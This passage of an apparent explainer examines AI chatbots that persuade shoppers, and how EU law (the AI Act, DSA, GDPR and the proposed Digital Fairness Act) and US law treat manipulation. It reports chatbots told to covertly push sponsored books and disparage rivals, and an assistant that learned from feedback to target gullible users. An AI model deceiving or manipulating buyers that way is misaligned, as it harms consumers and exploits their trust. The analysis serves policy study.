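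This claim is weaker when a customer shops by talking to a chatbot. The bookshop's readers could choose from five books, but the chatbot that promoted one of them also described the other four. Competition protects a buyer less if she learns about every competing product from the same biased source. Friends are still a useful check, though one friend's report about a chatbot may be misleading if the chatbot tells each person something different.

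Still, nearly four in ten readers rejected the sponsored books even when the chatbot was told to persuade, so the chatbot influenced their choices without determining them. Hayek's concession applies to complete control, and he didn't discuss how far Galbraith might be right if one seller had strong but incomplete influence.

### Buyers who learn the tricks

Another reply is that people get used to sales talk. Someone who has watched a countdown clock restart at midnight will probably ignore the next one. Marketing researchers call this understanding of sales tactics "persuasion knowledge".

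Pushy advertising may also put buyers off. In *Do Interruptions Pay Off* (Acquisti and Spiekermann, 2011), ads that interrupted people while they tested a computer game significantly lowered the amount they were willing to pay for a product associated with the advertiser's brand. Giving people some control over when the ads appeared did not clearly reduce this effect. An advertiser might overlook the effect if it measured only attention, but could learn to be less annoying if it measured purchases.

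Calo also expects some consumers to catch on. They may hide their identity or visit the same website at different times and with different browsers to compare prices. But even a buyer who avoids every trick this way loses time and money doing it.

Conversation makes it harder to learn to recognize the tricks. People usually learn from a mistake by discovering they made one, but the bookshop's buyers were mostly content with the books they had chosen. A warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference in a first encounter, though people might respond better after several encounters. A chatbot that answers questions also doesn't interrupt anyone, so it avoids the annoyance that Acquisti and Spiekermann measured.

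Shoppers also can't warn one another about a tailored sentence that only one of them has received. A system that keeps learning can replace a tactic once buyers recognise it. The reply therefore depends on whether buyers learn faster than the system, which an experiment with a single visit, like the bookshop one, can't show.

### Small effects, with exceptions

Most ads don't work very well, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they overpower people's judgement. The typical campaign in the 663 Facebook experiments raised outcomes close to a purchase by only 5 percent. If those outcomes were purchases, about 100 of every 105 would have happened anyway. eBay's search ads raised sales so little that they lost money on average.

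This is strong evidence against the fear that an ordinary ad controls the people who see it. It doesn't rule out a gradual erosion of autonomy, for two reasons. First, people see many ads. Rival shoe campaigns partly cancel each other, since a woman who buys one brand usually doesn't also buy the other, but together they may encourage her to buy more shoes.

Second, an average can hide large effects on a few people. If everyone starts out buying the same amount, an ad that makes one person in twenty buy twice as much has the same 5 percent average effect as an ad that makes everyone buy 5 percent more. The first ad would be much more worrying, especially if the people it affected had the least money or the weakest resistance.

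The reply is less reassuring about chatbots, because the chatbots in the bookshop changed far more choices than an ordinary ad does, though the readers had little at stake. The evidence on tailoring messages to each person is mixed, and much of a chatbot's advantage may come from general techniques that work on most people.

The effects of strong persuasion can also fade. The model that raised more for charity than professional canvassers did had no detectable effect on giving months later. This is some evidence that it didn't permanently change people's motives, but each person had only one conversation with it, and the argument about autonomy is about the effect of hundreds of conversations.

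### What would count as evidence

An experiment on gradual erosion could randomly give people one of two shopping assistants for a year, one that optimises for sales and one that treats all products evenly. Both groups would then visit an unfamiliar shop that had its own persuasive chatbot. Some of the shop's offers would be worse by any standard, such as the same pair of shoes at a higher price.

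If erosion occurs, people who had used the sales assistant should choose the worse offers more often than the other group, and the gap should widen with longer use and persist for some time after they stopped. If they did no worse than the other group, or did better because they had learned the tricks, that would count against erosion. If they made bad purchases through their old assistant but chose normally in the new shop, the assistant would have harmed them repeatedly without weakening their judgement.

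The test would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in bad choices from 10 to 12 percent. The result at Pandora suggests that it should also run for more than a month.

The researchers could test authenticity by telling both groups how their assistants had worked and asking which purchases they still endorsed. Users of the sales assistant might disown more purchases than the other group, just as some of the bookshop's buyers disowned theirs once they knew about the promotion.

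Klenk and Hancock identify a flaw in this measure. If a woman endorses a purchase, we can always ask how she came to endorse it. An assistant that had also changed her standards might do very well on the test. Researchers could reduce this problem by recording people's aims at the start of the year, then checking how far those aims had moved and asking the people or their friends what had caused the change.

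Meta could run a cheaper version of this study now, because millions of its users have already gone years without newsfeed ads. It could compare their spending and debts with those of other users, and test how well each group spots a bad offer. If the two groups did equally well on the test, that would be evidence against the claim that newsfeed ads erode people's ability to judge offers, although both groups would have seen plenty of other advertising.

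## European law on manipulation and explanation

The European Union has banned some manipulation by AI systems since February 2025, although nobody has yet run the year-long experiment that could show whether optimised selling weakens people's judgement. The ban covers systems that learn by themselves to manipulate people, but it would probably not stop a chatbot from covertly promoting books. EU law also gives people some rights to learn why a machine treated them as it did.

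### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, prohibits companies from supplying or using certain manipulative systems. A regulator has to establish four things:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective or the effect is to distort somebody's behaviour materially.
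3. The distortion appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to her or to other people, or is reasonably likely to.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They recommend a narrow reading because fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

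Manipulation can be prohibited even if nobody intended it. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many of them or because people's feedback rewards them. The chat assistant that singled out gullible users learned its tactics from feedback. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that a company can support its defence by showing that it complied with other laws, such as data protection law.

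Ordinary advertising is legal under the Act. Its preamble says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation, and the guidelines require more than a minor influence on behaviour for the ban to apply. PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act* quotes the legal researcher Théo Antunes, who more strictly limits persuasion to convincing people "through logical reasoning". Many lawful ads would fail that test. For example, a photograph of a happy runner in a shoe ad contains no argument, but it doesn't prevent anyone from making an informed decision about the shoes.

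### The bookshop's chatbot under the ban

If a European shop told its chatbot to push sponsored books strongly and never reveal this, as in the bookshop experiment, the first two conditions would seem fairly easy to meet. The chatbot would hide the promotion and talk down rival books, and the shop's instructions would be written evidence of its objective. Most of what the chatbot wrote might be true, but the Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the buyer's decision. The guidelines treat those cases as a source of inspiration.

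The experiment also gives good evidence of impaired decisions, since the instruction to persuade changed many readers' choices. Nobody can tell which readers those were, but a regulator doesn't need to identify them, because the technique only has to be likely to have this effect. With a real shop, a regulator may lack this evidence, because the shop may never have run the comparison.

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove, because the reader only gets one inexpensive, well-reviewed e-book instead of another. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and its significance depends partly on how severe and reversible it is and how vulnerable the affected people are. A slightly less suitable novel almost certainly doesn't meet this standard, though an unsuitable loan might.

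If a chatbot makes a million customers overpay by €2 each, together they lose €2 million. The guidelines count the number of people affected as a reason to consider harm significant, but they also say that the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case", which seems to exclude a €2 loss.

According to the guidelines, one purpose of the ban is to protect autonomy, but a loss of autonomy alone does not violate it. A regulator must also find some other harm. A man who wants new running shoes every season because of a shopping app may be unable to show such harm unless he has gone into debt.

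A regulator must also show a plausible causal link between the technique, the decision and the harm. The guidelines say that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about this link, but they don't say whether opacity should help the company or the regulator. An account of the model's internal computation would probably be of little use in showing the link. A description of its strategy, like the list of techniques from the bookshop, would be much more useful if the regulator could also show that the strategy changed what people bought.

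By December 2026 no regulator seems to have publicly used the ban against a sales system. An older consumer law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, is easier to use because it does not require proof of significant harm. It treats concealing commercial intent as misleading if this is likely to change the average consumer's decision, and it bans search results that fail to disclose paid placement. A shop that took money to promote books secretly would therefore probably be breaking EU law already. It could comply by disclosing the sponsorship, although labels barely weakened the chatbots' influence in the experiment.

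### Ad labels and public archives

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms, which publish material from their users, to label every ad and name the advertiser and whoever paid for it. They must also give the viewer meaningful information about the main parameters that determined who saw the ad and, where possible, how to change them.

Information about the main parameters used to target an ad can be true but nearly useless. If a shoe shop sets no limits on its audience, the main parameter is Meta's prediction that the viewer will respond, which is also the case for most of the ads she sees. Meta's "Why am I seeing this ad?" tool adds only a list of possible influences.

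The DSA also restricts profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things about someone. Platforms may not target ads using profiling based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. They also may not use profiling to show ads to anyone they are reasonably certain is a minor.

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must keep a public archive of ads, and each ad must remain searchable for a year after it last ran. An entry contains the ad, its advertiser, its main targeting parameters and the number of people it reached. Meta's archive also divides the European audience by age and gender, which helps researchers look for the kind of skew behind the Dutch and French discrimination rulings without buying any ads. Researchers used Upworthy's headlines to study what persuades people, but they can't do the same with these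 archives because they contain no clicks or purchases.

On 5 December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X. It cited X's misleading "verified" badges, its obstacles to researchers, and its ad archive, which was slow to use and left out information such as who had paid for an ad. On the same day, the Commission accepted binding promises from TikTok to include complete ads and advertisers' targeting choices in its archive. In 2024, LinkedIn had stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, after campaigners complained that this could reveal sensitive data. These cases concerned missing records and forbidden inputs, which regulators can check without knowing what a model has learned.

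A shop that sells only its own goods isn't a platform, so these rules wouldn't cover the bookshop's chatbot. It is less clear how they apply to a private conversation with an assistant. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's ads without personalisation in much of Europe. If the rules do cover those ads, the query that OpenAI's system writes from the conversation would be an obvious parameter to disclose.

### What counts as a meaningful explanation

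In the case behind the most detailed European ruling on explanations, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer too risky. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer asked for it.

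On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would meet the requirement. The Court suggested that a company might explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, a company could tell a customer that she would have passed if she had missed one payment in the past year instead of three.

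A company can't refuse to give an explanation just by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

The ruling requires an explanation of a decision, and a company may be able to give one without understanding the model's internal parts. It can change one fact and run the model again. In the earlier example of Meta's auction, the second shop's ad won because the model estimated the woman's chance of buying there at 1.2 percent. The ad would have lost if the estimate had been below 1.0 percent. Suppose Meta removes her visits to a running website and the estimate drops to 0.9 percent. Meta could then tell her that, without those visits, she would have seen the other shop's ad. To do this reliably, Meta would have to keep the version of the model that chose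 the ad.

She probably has no right to such an explanation. The ruling concerns decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, which a shoe ad is very unlikely to have. According to guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, most targeted advertising doesn't have such effects, but some may. Their example is a person in financial difficulty who keeps getting ads for high-interest loans. The GDPR grants the right "at least" in cases of significant automated decisions, so there is some room to argue for a wider right.

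The AI Act classes systems intended to place targeted job ads as high-risk. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, people will be able to request an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, but they will still have to find out about those decisions. A woman who never sees a job ad doesn't know there is a decision to ask about, even though the ad may matter as much as a phone contract.

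None of these rights gives a customer a description of the strategy a system has learned. Researchers have a better chance of getting the data to produce one. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from very large platforms under the DSA to study systemic risks. They would have to show how a study of selling techniques bears on those risks, and a platform could try to resist by citing trade secrets or security.

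### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act (DFA), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reported two weeks later that there was no timetable for adopting it. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force.

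Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that a similar ban in the DSA covers only platforms and exempts practices that fall under consumer or data protection law. The new ban would cover every trader with an online interface. Ten manipulative designs, such as false claims that a product is almost sold out, would always be illegal, and the Commission could add others.

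This ban could be much more useful than the AI Act's because it doesn't require significant harm. The Commission estimates that manipulative marketing tactics cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics*. That is about €23 per resident, far too little to count as significant harm to a typical person. It is unclear, however, whether the ban would cover a chatbot that openly promotes one book and praises four others so faintly that they seem worse. A court would have to decide whether the chatbot's sentences are part of how the shop operates its interface.

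The proposal is more cautious about personalisation. It would extend the DSA's limits on profiling minors and using sensitive data to all traders, without requiring them to collect extra data to identify minors. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the article on advertising contains no general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, although TechCentral.ie reported such restrictions and the option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a ban. A separate article protects vulnerable consumers from harmful personalised prices. Calo's doughnut shop, which texts a customer just when he is least able to resist, would therefore break the advertising article only if he was a minor or the shop used sensitive data. It might still break the general rules on unfair practices, under which personal circumstances could make someone vulnerable.

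Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that change, among others, in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They also want the Commission to be able to update the whole list of banned practices, including those that happen offline. For AI agents that conclude contracts, the proposal would require businesses to ask customers at first use whether they want to confirm every purchase or only some, such as those above a certain price. This would give customers some control over how much an assistant like OpenAI's "dots" can buy, but not over how it chooses among products.

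Consumer groups mostly support the proposal but wanted more. BEUC's *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) calls it "much-needed". BEUC's earlier *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) asked for a new definition of the average consumer that recognises that anyone can be vulnerable online. The proposal keeps the average consumer as its usual yardstick, according to Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Dachwitz's *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity", 2026) objects that the proposal leaves people unprotected against online tracking and the trade in personal data, which supply much of what ad systems learn from.

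Industry groups questioned the need for a new law before the proposal appeared. DIGITALEUROPE's *DFA Industry Joint Letter* (2026), sent in March, argued that the evidence was too weak and cited an October 2024 opinion from the Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board. That opinion concerned an earlier review of consumer law, so it doesn't establish whether the evidence for the final proposal is good enough. The objection still has some merit, because counting the websites that use manipulative designs doesn't show how many purchases those designs change. Randomised tests could show this, but businesses hold most of the data.

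### The American approach

The United States has no general federal ban on manipulative AI and relies largely on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice, so a chatbot that hid paid promotion could well break the law. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The Federal Trade Commission has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so the €2 overcharge that the AI Act would probably miss might count. The commission enforces the law, and in September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. American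 lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, but no general federal law gives people a right to learn why they saw an ad.
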